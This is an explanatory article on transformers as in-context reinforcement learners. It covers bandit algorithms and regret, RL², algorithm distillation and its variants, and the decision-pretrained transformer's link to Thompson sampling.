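# Transformers as in-context reinforcement learners and the limits of their exploration

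## What does it mean for a model to do reinforcement learning in its context?

A model does in-context reinforcement learning when it improves by trial and error while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. The context is the input the model receives when it chooses its next output. It is a sequence of tokens, the small units a model reads, which may represent text or something else. If the context holds a record of earlier attempts at a task and the rewards that followed, the model may do better on its tenth attempt than on its first. Most current work is on transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this kind of research back to 2016 and the name to *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022).

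In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and aims to collect as much reward as possible in the long run. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in a situation. An episode is one attempt at a task, from its start to its end or reset, and a trajectory is the record of observations, actions and rewards in that attempt. In most modern systems a neural network represents the policy, and learning means changing the network's weights. The agent gathers experience, the training algorithm adjusts each weight slightly to increase reward, and the agent returns to the task with the new weights.

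### A policy that reads its own past

Put the trajectories of all of a learner's episodes end to end, from the first clumsy attempts to the last good ones, and the result is a learning history. Laskin and colleagues write it as

$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, r_0, \dots, o_t, a_t, r_t),$$

with $o$ for observations, $a$ for actions and $r$ for rewards. They then consider a policy that takes such a history, together with the current observation, and returns probabilities over actions. If the history is long enough to span several rounds of learning, they call this policy an *algorithm*.

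Seen from outside, a reinforcement-learning program is exactly a fixed function from histories to action probabilities. Imagine the program sealed in a box with its network, training code and memory. Observations and rewards go in, actions come out, and the probability of each action depends on everything that went in before. Conversely, a fixed function whose actions get better as the history grows is a learner to anyone outside the box. Suppose there are ten doors in a row, with a prize behind the same door on every attempt. The rule "if the last door had the prize, open it again; otherwise, open the next one" never changes, yet it opens the right door every time from the eleventh attempt at the latest. A rule that reads only the current observation can't do this, because it sees the same ten closed doors on every attempt.

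Laskin and colleagues use the terms *in-weights learning* for learning by gradient-based changes to the parameters and *in-context learning* for learning from the input alone. Changes to the weights persist after the experience that produced them is gone, but anything learned only in context is lost when the context is cleared. In-context learning also takes less compute because, as Moeini and colleagues point out, it does not need the backward pass that a weight update usually requires.

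In-context learning first became familiar in a supervised form, in which a prompt contains a few questions with their right answers, then a new question, and the model continues the pattern. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt with lists of numbers and a target value for each, from which a language model can produce predictions much like those of a regression. In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the right answers. The record contains only the agent's actions and the rewards they earned, not the rewards it would have earned by acting differently. The agent's choices also determine what enters the record, so an agent that tries only a few actions has little to learn from. Krishnamurthy and colleagues list three capabilities that a decision-making agent needs: generalisation, exploration and planning,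 of which supervised learning requires only generalisation.

For a language model the set-up can be very plain. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) defines the context before attempt $t$ as

$$C_t = (\phi(\tau_1, r_1), \dots, \phi(\tau_{t-1}, r_{t-1})),$$

where $\tau_i$ is the trajectory of attempt $i$, $r_i$ is its reward, and $\phi$ is whatever procedure turns the pair into text. In the simplest version $\phi$ pastes both into a fixed template. The policy changes from attempt to attempt because $C_t$ changes, and for no other reason.

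### Bandits and regret

Exploration means choosing an action for the information it yields, while exploitation means choosing the one that looks best so far. The standard problem for studying the tension between them is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing several slot machines. In the version described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), an algorithm picks one of $K$ arms in each of $T$ rounds and receives a random reward from that arm's distribution, which is fixed but unknown. It does not see the rewards the other arms would have given. Medical trials originally motivated the problem. Each treatment is an arm, and a doctor who gives a patient one drug does not find out how the same patient would have done on another.

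Regret measures performance. Write $\mu(a)$ for the mean reward of arm $a$, $\mu^*$ for the best of these means and $a_t$ for the arm picked in round $t$. Then

$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

This is the expected reward lost by not choosing the best arm every time. The formula uses the arms' mean rewards rather than the actual payouts, so a lucky streak on a bad arm does not reduce the calculated loss.

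How regret grows with $T$ matters most. If it grows more slowly than $T$, the loss per round, $R(T)/T$, shrinks towards zero. If it grows linearly, the loss per round stays at some positive level. An algorithm that always picks arms at random has linear regret because it never uses what it has learned. For an algorithm that does use what it has learned, linear regret suggests a failure to explore. Suppose such an algorithm kept sampling every arm. Each arm's average would converge on its true mean, and the algorithm would settle on the best arm. If it settles on a worse one, it must have stopped sampling the best arm while its estimate of that arm was still too low.

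### Greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling

The greedy rule tries each arm once and from then on picks the arm with the best average reward so far:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \bar\mu_t(a),$$

where $\bar\mu_t(a)$ is the sum of the rewards from arm $a$ divided by $n_t(a)$, the number of times the algorithm has pulled it. The count enters only through the average. One pull and a thousand pulls carry the same authority.

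UCB, for upper confidence bound, adds a bonus that depends on the count. In the version that Slivkins presents,

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \left[ \bar\mu_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \log T}{n_t(a)}} \right].$$

The second term is the half-width of a confidence interval, so the bracket is roughly the highest mean consistent with the data. An arm can score highly because its rewards have been high or because the algorithm has hardly tried it, and both are reasons to pull it. Each pull reduces the arm's bonus, which helps correct a score that was too optimistic. Slivkins proves that the expected regret of this rule is at most of order $\sqrt{KT \log T}$ on any bandit with rewards between 0 and 1. On a given bandit it is also at most of order $\log T \sum_a 1/\Delta(a)$, where $\Delta(a) = \mu^* - \mu(a)$ is the gap between arm $a$ and the best arm and the sum runs over the inferior arms. Both bounds grow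 much more slowly than $T$, and neither leaves much room for improvement. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes that every algorithm has regret of order at least $\sqrt{KT}$ on some instance.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores by chance. For arms that pay 1 or 0, it keeps a belief about each arm's success probability in the form of a Beta distribution with two parameters. Both start at 1, which treats all probabilities as equally likely. A payout of 1 adds one to $\alpha_k$, and a payout of 0 adds one to $\beta_k$. In each round the rule draws one plausible value per arm and takes the best arm under that draw:

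$$\hat\theta_k \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha_k, \beta_k), \qquad a_t = \arg\max_k \hat\theta_k.$$

Thompson sampling picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with three arms. The first has produced a reward 600 times in 1,000 tries, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five. A greedy algorithm picks the first and will probably keep doing so forever. Thompson sampling picks the first with probability about 0.82, the second almost never, and the third with probability about 0.18. The second and third arms have the same average, but only the third might still turn out to be better than the first. Posterior sampling, the general form of the method, samples a complete model of the environment from its current beliefs and acts as if that model were true.

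### How greedy locks itself in

Take five arms that pay 1 or 0. The best pays 1 with probability 0.6, the other four with probability 0.4. (Krishnamurthy and colleagues use this bandit as their main test of language models.) Greedy begins by trying each arm once. Suppose the best arm happens to pay 0 and at least one of the others pays 1. The probability of that is

$$0.4 \times (1 - 0.6^4) \approx 0.35.$$

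From this point, greedy never pulls the best arm again. The best arm's average is 0 after one pull, while the arm that returned 1 has an average of at least $1/n$ after $n$ pulls, even if all its other pulls return 0. So in every later round some other arm has a higher average, and greedy picks that arm. The estimate for the best arm stays at 0, because only pulling that arm again could correct it.

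Each round after that loses $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ in expected reward. Over 100 rounds the loss after the first five tries is 19, and over 10,000 rounds it is close to 2,000. Averaged over all runs, this kind of lock-in alone loses about 0.07 per round, so expected regret grows at least linearly. The true figure is higher because greedy can abandon the best arm in other ways. For example, the best arm might return 1 and then 0 twice, which leaves its average at one third while another arm's average stays near its true mean of 0.4.

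UCB recovers easily from the same bad start. With $T = 100$ and natural logarithms, the bonus after one pull is about 3.03, so the best arm scores 3.03 even with an average reward of 0. An arm that has given a reward of 1 on each of three pulls scores 2.75. UCB therefore pulls each of the other four arms at most twice more after its first pull before returning to the best arm, by round 14 at the latest. Under Thompson sampling, the belief about the best arm becomes Beta(1, 2), and a draw from that distribution still exceeds 0.5 one time in four.

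*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* attributes the lock-in to partial feedback. If the algorithm saw every arm's reward in every round, greedy would work, because it would be doing ordinary statistical estimation. Adding randomness to the choice rule does not always prevent lock-in. *Garbage In, Reward Out* (2018) proves a linear lower bound on regret for one bootstrapping rule, which estimates each arm's value from random resamples of its past rewards. If an arm's only observed reward is 0, every resample gives it an estimate of 0.

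Greedy can fail even after many initial tries per arm. The textbook example, with one try per arm, doesn't show this, because the chance that the best arm pays 0 on every one of many tries is tiny. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *Bandit Social Learning*, then prove that greedy fails far more generally, with a failure probability that does not fall exponentially as the initial sample grows. They also study rules that stay within confidence intervals of a constant width factor $\eta$. These fail with probability at least $e^{-O(\eta)}$, so a bonus that is too small makes lock-in rarer but leaves regret linear. The factor has to grow like $\log T$, as it does in UCB.

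The greedy algorithm works well in some bandits. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) characterises exactly when it succeeds in bandits whose arms carry information about one another. It succeeds, for example, with two arms whose means add up to a known value, because pulling either arm also gives information about the other. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) finds near-optimal results for greedy when the number of arms is very large. It also notes that greedy's regret has a large variance, since many runs incur no regret after the first pulls while a few incur it in every round. A test for exploration that uses only a handful of short runs can therefore easily miss the failures.

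### RL² and reward over several episodes

People designed each of these rules by hand. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) showed that a network could acquire such a rule through training. Both used recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time and carry a hidden state, a vector of numbers, from each step to the next. This approach is a form of meta-reinforcement learning, in which a model trains across many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one.

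Duan and colleagues draw a task at random from some distribution and let the network attempt it for $n$ episodes. At every step the network receives the new state, its last action, the reward and a flag for the end of an episode. The hidden state survives from one episode to the next, and the experimenters wipe it only when a new task begins. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, which changes the weights, then trains the network to maximise (leaving out discounting)

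$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}} \left[ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t} r_t^{(i)} \right],$$

where $r_t^{(i)}$ is the reward at step $t$ of episode $i$. The outer sum does the work. With reward added up over all $n$ episodes, an unrewarding action in the first episode is worth taking if what it reveals pays off in the others. Nobody has to add an exploration bonus. Since the best possible total on each task is a fixed number, maximising this sum amounts to minimising regret. In one of their experiments the network has to find a target in a maze that stays the same for the whole series of episodes, and the best strategy is to search efficiently in the first episode and go straight to the target afterwards.

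Duan and colleagues compared the trained network on bandits with hand-designed rules, including the Gittins index, which is the optimal Bayesian solution when the horizon is infinite and later rewards are discounted. They drew each arm's success probability uniformly between 0 and 1 and averaged total reward over 1,000 bandits.

| Pulls and arms | Greedy | UCB | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
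|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pulls, 5 arms | 6.6 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 pulls, 10 arms | 77.1 | 82.4 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 500 pulls, 5 arms | 380.6 | 405.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 pulls, 50 arms | 402.8 | 457.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With ten pulls there is hardly time to benefit from exploring, and the greedy strategy does about as well as the others, but with 500 it falls behind. At 500 pulls the trained network clearly beats the greedy strategy but trails the Gittins index, most of all with 50 arms. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins index's choices, and it then performed as well as the index. So the network could represent a better rule than the one it had learned through reinforcement learning.

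Wang and colleagues trained their network on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each, then fixed its weights and tested it on new bandits. It did better than UCB and Thompson sampling and worse than the Gittins index, though the published curves average the best five of 100 training configurations. When they removed only the reward from the network's input, performance fell to chance, which is good evidence that the network had been learning from reward within each task.

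It is less clear how well such a learned rule generalizes. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), the network approximates the best possible Bayesian strategy for its distribution of tasks if it is expressive enough and training finds the global optimum. This guarantee does not cover tasks outside that distribution. Moeini and colleagues report that the early systems did well only on tasks similar to those they had trained on. They mention the hypothesis that these networks identified which training task the new one most resembled and acted as if it were that task. This would also improve performance over episodes, but it is a much weaker ability than a general learning algorithm.

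The 2016 networks explore because their training rewarded them for it, and the transformers of Laskin and colleagues explore because they imitate the learning histories of algorithms that do. Standard training for a general-purpose language model includes neither kind of training, but people already use such models as agents, with the results of earlier attempts pasted into the prompt. Do these models explore without being trained to?

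## How does a transformer learn to improve by imitating learning histories?

In 2022, Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind recorded ordinary reinforcement-learning programs as they learned, which produced training data full of exploration. They then trained a transformer to predict what each program would do next, a method they call algorithm distillation. The transformer is trained only to imitate, not to collect reward, but on a new task it performs poorly at first and improves from episode to episode.

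### Recording a learner and predicting its next move

Laskin and colleagues draw a task at random and run a source algorithm, which can be any reinforcement-learning algorithm, until it masters the task. They save the whole learning history, including failures, then repeat the process with a fresh learner on another task, for thousands of runs.

Next they train a causal transformer, which bases each prediction only on earlier parts of the sequence. A full history is too long for it because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length. So they cut random slices from the histories, each long enough to span several episodes, and train the transformer to predict the learner's action at every step of a slice.

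At test time, the transformer starts a new task with frozen weights and an empty context. It chooses an action, the environment returns a reward and a new observation, and the whole step is added to the context. The context holds only the last $c$ steps, so older steps eventually drop out, but it is not cleared when an episode ends.

The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log P_\theta\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\right),$$

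where $n$ runs over the recorded tasks, $\theta$ stands for the transformer's weights, and $h_{t-1}$ is the history up to the previous step. It is the usual loss for predicting the next item in a sequence, and it is small when the transformer gave high probability to the actions the learner really took. Rewards enter only as part of the history, whereas RL² trains its network to maximise them.

Learning to predict a learner's actions can produce improvement because accurate prediction requires tracking how the learner improves. For example, a learner in a maze might reach the goal in one episode out of five at one point in training and in four out of five later. In a slice of the history between those points, the policy is better at the end than at the start. A transformer that reproduced the average behaviour in the slice would put too little probability on the good moves near the end, which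 would raise its loss. To predict better, it has to estimate from the context where the goal is, how good the learner has become, and how its behaviour is changing. In deployment, the transformer takes the actions it predicts. It acts slightly better than the episodes in its context, and the better episodes then enter the context and inform its next predictions.

Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, work out what the loss would produce in the ideal case. It reaches its minimum when the transformer's probabilities match those in the recorded histories. Write $M$ for the task and $x_t$ for everything seen so far, including the current observation. Bayes' rule then splits the ideal policy into two factors:

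$$\pi^*(a_t \mid x_t) = \sum_M P(M \mid x_t)\, P_{\text{source}}(a_t \mid x_t, M).$$

The first is the probability of each task given the history, and the second is what the source algorithm would do at this point in that task. Ma and colleagues describe the result as a form of posterior sampling.

How much the first factor matters depends on the source. UCB chooses actions from pulls and rewards alone, so with a complete history the second factor is the same for every $M$, and the formula reduces to a copy of UCB. If the source learns with a neural network, the slice does not contain everything that shaped the network's weights, so inferring the task helps to predict the next action. The transformer can then use regularities across thousands of tasks, which no single run of the source had access to.

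Earlier transformers had imitated agents without learning to improve in context. DeepMind's Gato imitated experts, whose records contain no learning. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer trained on the records of learning agents playing Atari games, but methods of this type used contexts of only 10 to 17 steps in games that can last thousands of steps. Laskin and colleagues argue that such short contexts cannot show any progress.

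### Bandits, dark rooms and a water maze

The first experiment uses a bandit with 10 arms and 100 pulls, with UCB as the source algorithm. The reward was under odd-numbered arms 95 per cent of the time during training, and under even-numbered arms 95 per cent of the time in the test. Algorithm distillation and RL² both learned well on tasks like those in training, but only algorithm distillation still learned well after the switch, when it performed almost as well as UCB. This is probably because UCB treats all arms alike, so the rule behind the recorded actions is the same before and after the switch. RL² was trained to maximise reward, and favouring odd arms was a good way to do that during training.

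The other environments are mazes with an invisible goal, which the agent can find only by reaching it and receiving the reward. Laskin and colleagues chose them so that no amount of prior training would let an agent solve a new task without exploring it first.

In Dark Room, the agent moves on a 9 by 9 grid and observes only its own coordinates. It starts each 20-step episode at the centre and earns a reward of 1 whenever it is on the goal square. A hard version uses a 17 by 17 grid and gives the reward only once per episode. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent starts on a random square and has 50 steps to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, each worth a reward of 1. There are $81^2 = 6{,}561$ combinations of key and door, and the training data covered fewer than 2,000 of them. Watermaze is a three-dimensional space that the agent sees as first-person pixel images. A hidden platform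 can be anywhere in it, so the number of tasks is infinite.

For the three grid worlds, Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 histories from A3C, an algorithm in which many copies of an agent act in parallel and update one shared network. For Watermaze, they collected 4,000 from a version of DQN, which learns to estimate the long-run value of each action. They averaged all results over 100 test runs, 20 for each of five trained models.

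Algorithm distillation improved in context in every environment. In the grid worlds, its final performance matched that of RL², which had trained for a billion steps of direct interaction. Laskin and colleagues treat RL² as an approximate upper bound. In Watermaze, algorithm distillation came within 13 per cent of RL². In Key-to-Door, the transformer reached near-optimal reward on combinations that were mostly new to it, which is good evidence that it had not simply memorised its training tasks.

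The most informative comparison is with expert distillation, which uses the same architecture, multi-episode context and loss, but trains only on data from learners that have already mastered their tasks. Its performance stayed flat or got worse over the test on Dark Room, its hard version and Watermaze. Experts go straight to the goal, so the training data contained no examples of searching, which is the first thing the transformer needs to do on a new task. It improved slightly in Key-to-Door, where the random starting square sometimes puts the agent next to the key. The long context therefore doesn't produce the improvement unless the data also show an agent learning.

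In another test, Laskin and colleagues filled the transformer's context in advance with episodes from various stages of a source learner's history on a held-out Dark Room task, from almost random to almost expert. Expert distillation roughly maintained the starting policy's performance. Algorithm distillation improved every policy until it was close to optimal, and did so faster when the starting policy was better.

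In-context learning depends heavily on the number of training tasks. In Key-to-Door, models trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks showed no in-context learning on new ones. Models trained on 37, 75 or 151 tasks improved slightly over the course of 300 episodes, and the best models had trained on 1,212 or 2,424 tasks, or 18 and 37 per cent of all possible tasks. The method also needed some ordinary tuning. Randomly hiding 30 to 50 per cent of the input tokens during training worked best in Key-to-Door, and label smoothing, a standard way to prevent overconfident predictions, helped in the hard Dark Room.

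Laskin and colleagues also trained the same transformer with contexts of different lengths in one of the grid worlds. It first showed signs of improvement with a context about one episode long, probably because such a context still holds most of the previous episode when a new one starts. Near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes. Consistent with this, the transformer attended to steps from several earlier episodes when it chose an action.

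### Faster than its source, with a slightly lower ceiling

On new tasks, the transformer needed far fewer steps than the algorithm it had imitated, in large part because of how the researchers recorded the data. In the grid worlds, A3C ran 100 actors at once. All of them contributed experience to the shared network, so each actor's policy improved quickly with little experience of its own. Laskin and colleagues saved each actor's history separately, and a transformer that imitates one of these histories reproduces its fast improvement while acting alone. It lacks the experience of the other 99 actors, but it can make up for some of that with what it has learned about the whole family of tasks.

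The speed-up does not depend on parallel actors. In a separate experiment, Laskin and colleagues ran A3C with a single actor on 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes each, then kept only every tenth episode. In the resulting 200-episode histories, the policy improved about ten times as much per episode as in the originals, and the transformer learned to improve at this faster rate. However, removing too many episodes makes in-context learning unstable.

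The source algorithm still ended slightly higher. Laskin and colleagues did not test why, but they point out that the source trains a separate network for each task, while the transformer uses one set of weights for all of them. The transformer also could not end above the source by imitating it exactly, and imitation errors will often leave it a bit short because the loss does not train it to make up the difference. The queue discards old episodes, which may also contribute to the gap.

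*Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper*, a LessWrong post written soon after the results came out, argues against interpreting the experiments as reinforcement learning. One alternative it suggests is that the transformer copies the previous episode whenever that episode went well. This would work in Dark Room, where every episode starts at the centre, so an agent that found the reward once could keep replaying the same moves. It would fail in Key-to-Door, where the starting square changes and the agent has to reach a remembered place by a new route. But a rule such as "wander until you find a reward, then go back to where it was" would account for most of the results in the mazes. Following this rule is still improvement by trial and error with fixed weights, so it counts as in-context reinforcement learning as defined earlier. However, it is much less than a general learning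 algorithm, and the maze experiments don't show which of the two the transformer learned. The bandit experiment is better evidence that the transformer copied the source's rule, because it kept up with UCB on tasks that were rare in its training.

### Histories without a learner

Recording learning histories by training thousands of agents to mastery takes a lot of compute, and reinforcement-learning runs often fail or need careful tuning. In *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) avoid this by adding noise to a policy that already solves the task. At each step, the agent takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and follows the policy otherwise. $\varepsilon$ starts at 1 and falls slightly after every action until it reaches 0, and about the last tenth of the data has no noise. The resulting data looks like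 the history of an agent that starts with no knowledge of the task and becomes an expert.

In Dark Room and Key-to-Door, the policy was a program with access to the goal's location. Transformers trained on these artificial histories learned in context about as well as those trained on real ones, and both did far better than expert distillation.

The result is also relevant to the forum post's objection. The demonstrator had the solution from the first step, and its rewards had no influence on what it did next. No learning rule produced these histories, so a transformer trained on them can't be recovering a source algorithm's update rule. But the data do link histories to goals. The best prediction is another random move while the context shows only aimless movement and no reward, and a step towards the goal once the context reveals it. A transformer that acts on these predictions searches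 first and exploits afterwards. So in these mazes at least, the behaviour that Laskin and colleagues observed does not require a distilled algorithm in any strict sense.

Zisman and colleagues then stopped the noise from falling to zero, so that even the best episodes in the data were poor. The transformers outperformed them:

| Environment | Mean reward of the best policy in the data | Mean reward of the transformer |
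|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Key-to-Door | 1.0 | 1.74 |
| Watermaze | 0.52 | 0.92 |

A second suggestion in the LessWrong post may help to explain this. Good behaviour is more predictable than bad because random errors are spread across all the available moves, while correct moves are consistent. A model that favours its most probable actions will therefore act better than its data.

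There is a limit to how bad the data can be. In Key-to-Door, Zisman and colleagues tried demonstrators that earned 50, 30 and 15 per cent of the optimal reward. At 30 per cent, the transformer still beat its demonstrator, although it struggled to find the door. At 15 per cent, the demonstrator rarely opened the door, and the transformer learned only to pick up the key.

The pace of improvement in the data also mattered. With the amount of data held constant, the best results came from histories in which the noise faded over 2,000 episodes per goal. When it faded over 200, the data contained too little exploration, and when it faded over 4,000 or 10,000, progress was so slow that a context of limited length could barely show it. This probably also helps explain why keeping every tenth episode worked so well in 2022. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey,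 calls the distribution of histories the critical design variable of the method and adds that a model may learn to adapt to changing tasks or rewards if its training histories include such changes.

The noise method still requires a reasonably good policy for every training task. In *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) changed the transformer instead of the data. They drew on earlier research on induction heads, parts of a transformer's attention that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieve what followed it. Transformers normally develop these heads during training but are slow to develop versions that match several tokens in a row, so the researchers built this mechanism in from the start. An n-gram head compares the last $n$ items in the context with everything before them and restricts attention to places where the same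 sequence occurred. In a grid world, the items can be squares or whole steps with action and reward. For images, a separate network first converts each picture into a small grid of code numbers, and two pictures match only if all their numbers agree.

With n-gram heads, a transformer trained on only 100 Key-to-Door goals came close to optimal performance on new goals. Its training data came to 7.5 million steps, whereas the corresponding experiment from 2022 generated 204.8 million, about 27 times as many. This ratio compares two separate studies, but the researchers also trained an ordinary transformer on the same 100 goals, and it did not learn to generalise. The heads also made tuning easier. In one Dark Room setting, finding an optimal model took a little over 20 random choices of training settings with the heads and more than 400 without them. When the researchers shuffled the matches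 so that the heads attended to the wrong places, performance in a three-dimensional maze fell from around 0.7 to 0.51, about the same as for a transformer without the heads (0.52). The heads did not help when there were only 10 training goals.

An n-gram head finds the last time the agent was in the same situation and retrieves what came next. Its success suggests that much of what transformers learn from histories in these mazes is this kind of lookup, which again favours the more modest interpretation of the 2022 results.

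### Longer memories

The method still needs a long context, which Laskin and colleagues named as its main limitation. Four episodes of Key-to-Door take 200 steps, or 600 tokens if each observation, action and reward is one token. A single Atari episode can run to thousands of steps, and with quadratic attention, a context ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much compute.

Harder tasks may also need more than four episodes. Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, tested the method on four simulated robots with episodes of 50 to 200 steps. Mamba replaces attention with a state that it updates at each step, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence. For a two-link arm that had to reach a hidden point, a short context was the most efficient. For a running robot that had to discover the desired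 speed, only the model whose context held an entire thinned-out learning history learned properly. In the hardest task, a four-legged robot had to discover which direction to run. The longest contexts did best there, though shorter ones worked to some extent. Mamba outperformed a transformer of similar size on all four tasks, by a small margin on two of them. The rule of two to four episodes thus seems to be specific to small grid worlds. Beaussant and Mounsif averaged over only three trained models with ten test tasks each, so the smaller differences may not replicate.

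Recurrent algorithm distillation, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2026, keeps the transformer but summarises its past. Recent steps stay in a working memory in full. When this is full, a second transformer compresses it, together with the existing summary, into a fixed number of learned vectors, 15 or 60 in their experiments. A gate then blends the result $c$ with the old summary $z$:

$$z \leftarrow (1-g) \odot z + g \odot (c + \delta).$$

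Here $g$ is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that sets how much of each entry to overwrite, $\delta$ is a small learned correction, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The network computes both $g$ and $\delta$ from $z$ and $c$. A few of the most recent steps stay in the working memory, and the cycle repeats. The summary does not grow as the history gets longer.

One test of the recurrent version used a bandit task with an interruption. The agent pulls arms 50 times, takes a series of meaningless random actions with no reward, then pulls arms on the same bandit another 50 times. The training histories again came from UCB and had 50-step interruptions. An ordinary distilled transformer with a short context did well without the interruption, but the interruption pushed the early pulls out of its context, so it had to explore again. A version with a context longer than the whole training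 history coped with 50-step interruptions but did much worse at 100 and 200 steps. The recurrent version matched UCB at 100 and 200 steps, even though it had not trained on interruptions of those lengths.

In Dark Room and Key-to-Door the recurrent version collected more reward than ordinary algorithm distillation, and on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, it generally matched or exceeded it. It did so at a lower cost per action:

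| Environment | Context, ordinary (tokens) | Context, recurrent (tokens) | Operations per action, ordinary | Operations per action, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted bandit (long context) | 900 | 165 | 263.4 million | 43.0 million |
| Dark Room | 240 | 90 | 144.8 million | 27.8 million |
| Key-to-Door | 300 | 216 | 203.4 million | 85.9 million |
| Meta-World | 1,200 | 300 | 1.84 billion | 130.6 million |

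The ordinary models in the last three rows had contexts of two to four episodes, in line with the recommendation from the 2022 experiments. The comparison doesn't show how they would have done with much longer contexts.

Compression also makes training harder. The compressor must be trained first, and on the interrupted bandit the recurrent model took about 60,000 further updates to reach its best performance. The long-context model had overtaken the short-context one after 25,000 to 30,000 updates. Ma and colleagues name training stability as a key limitation, because the error signal has to travel back through many rounds of compression.

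Four years after its introduction, algorithm distillation serves mainly as a baseline and a starting point for variants. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) compares its own method with it. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) includes it among the methods for agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and one variant adds the partner's last action to the input. The models are still much smaller than language models. The n-gram transformer has 20 million parameters, and the largest that Beaussant and Mounsif trained has 14 million. Imitating a learner is also not always the best option. Ma and colleagues found that a decision-pretrained transformer collected more reward in Key-to-Door than either form of algorithm distillation, but it requires the optimal action for every training task, which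 a learning history does not supply.

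## Can exploration arise from training a model only to predict the best action?

The decision-pretrained transformer, introduced in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023), is trained only to predict the best action. Its training data need not show a learner improving, and its loss doesn't reward exploration, yet in bandits it explores about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling. According to the paper, this is because a model that predicts the best action well must spread its probability over the actions that might still be best, and sampling from those probabilities is a known way to explore.

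### A record, a query and a label

To make one training example, Lee and colleagues draw a task at random and record some interactions with it, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The actions can come from an expert or a learning algorithm, but random ones are enough. They then pick another state, the query, and label it with the optimal action for that task. The transformer is trained to predict this label from the recorded interactions and the query. A bandit has only one state, so the query is always the same and the label is the best arm.

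The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P_\theta\left(a^* \mid s_{\text{query}}, D_j\right)\right],$$

where $a^*$ is the label and $D_j$ is the first $j$ interactions in the record. The label is the same for every $j$, so the model has to answer the same question with little evidence and with a lot. In algorithm distillation the label is whatever the learner did next, good or bad.

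After training, the weights stay fixed and there are two ways to use the model. If a fixed dataset from a new task is available, it goes into the context and the model takes the action with the highest predicted probability. If the model must gather its own data, it starts with an empty context, samples each action from its predicted probabilities, and adds every finished episode to the context.

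### Why sampling the prediction is Thompson sampling

The loss is smallest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies of the labels among all examples with the same record and query. Write $M$ for the task and $\pi^*_M$ for its optimal policy. The ideal prediction is then

$$P^*(a \mid s, D) = \sum_M P(M \mid D)\, \pi^*_M(a \mid s).$$

This is the formula that Ma and colleagues derived for algorithm distillation, with the optimal policy in place of the source algorithm. In a bandit, $\pi^*_M$ puts all its probability on the best arm of task $M$, so the sum is the posterior probability that arm $a$ is the best one. Thompson sampling picks each arm with this probability. Sampling from the ideal prediction therefore does the same thing, without anyone having to write down a prior or compute a posterior. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* had made the same argument in 2019,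 describing a Thompson sampler as a system that predicts an expert's actions and then samples from its predictions.

Suppose there are two equally likely tasks. In one, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and arm 2 with probability 0.2. In the other, the probabilities are reversed. When the context is empty, half of the training examples have the label "arm 1", so the ideal output is 50/50. Now suppose the context contains one pull of arm 1, with a reward of 1. A pull of arm 1 gives this reward in 80 per cent of cases in the first task and 20 per cent in the second, so 80 per cent of training examples with this context have the label "arm 1", and the ideal output becomes 80/20.

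These probabilities minimize the average loss. On examples with this context, an output of 80/20 has an average loss of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for 50/50 and 0.93 for 99/1. The loss for 99/1 is high because arm 2 is still the correct label in one example out of five. A second reward from arm 1 would move the ideal output to about 94/6, while a 0 would return it to 50/50.

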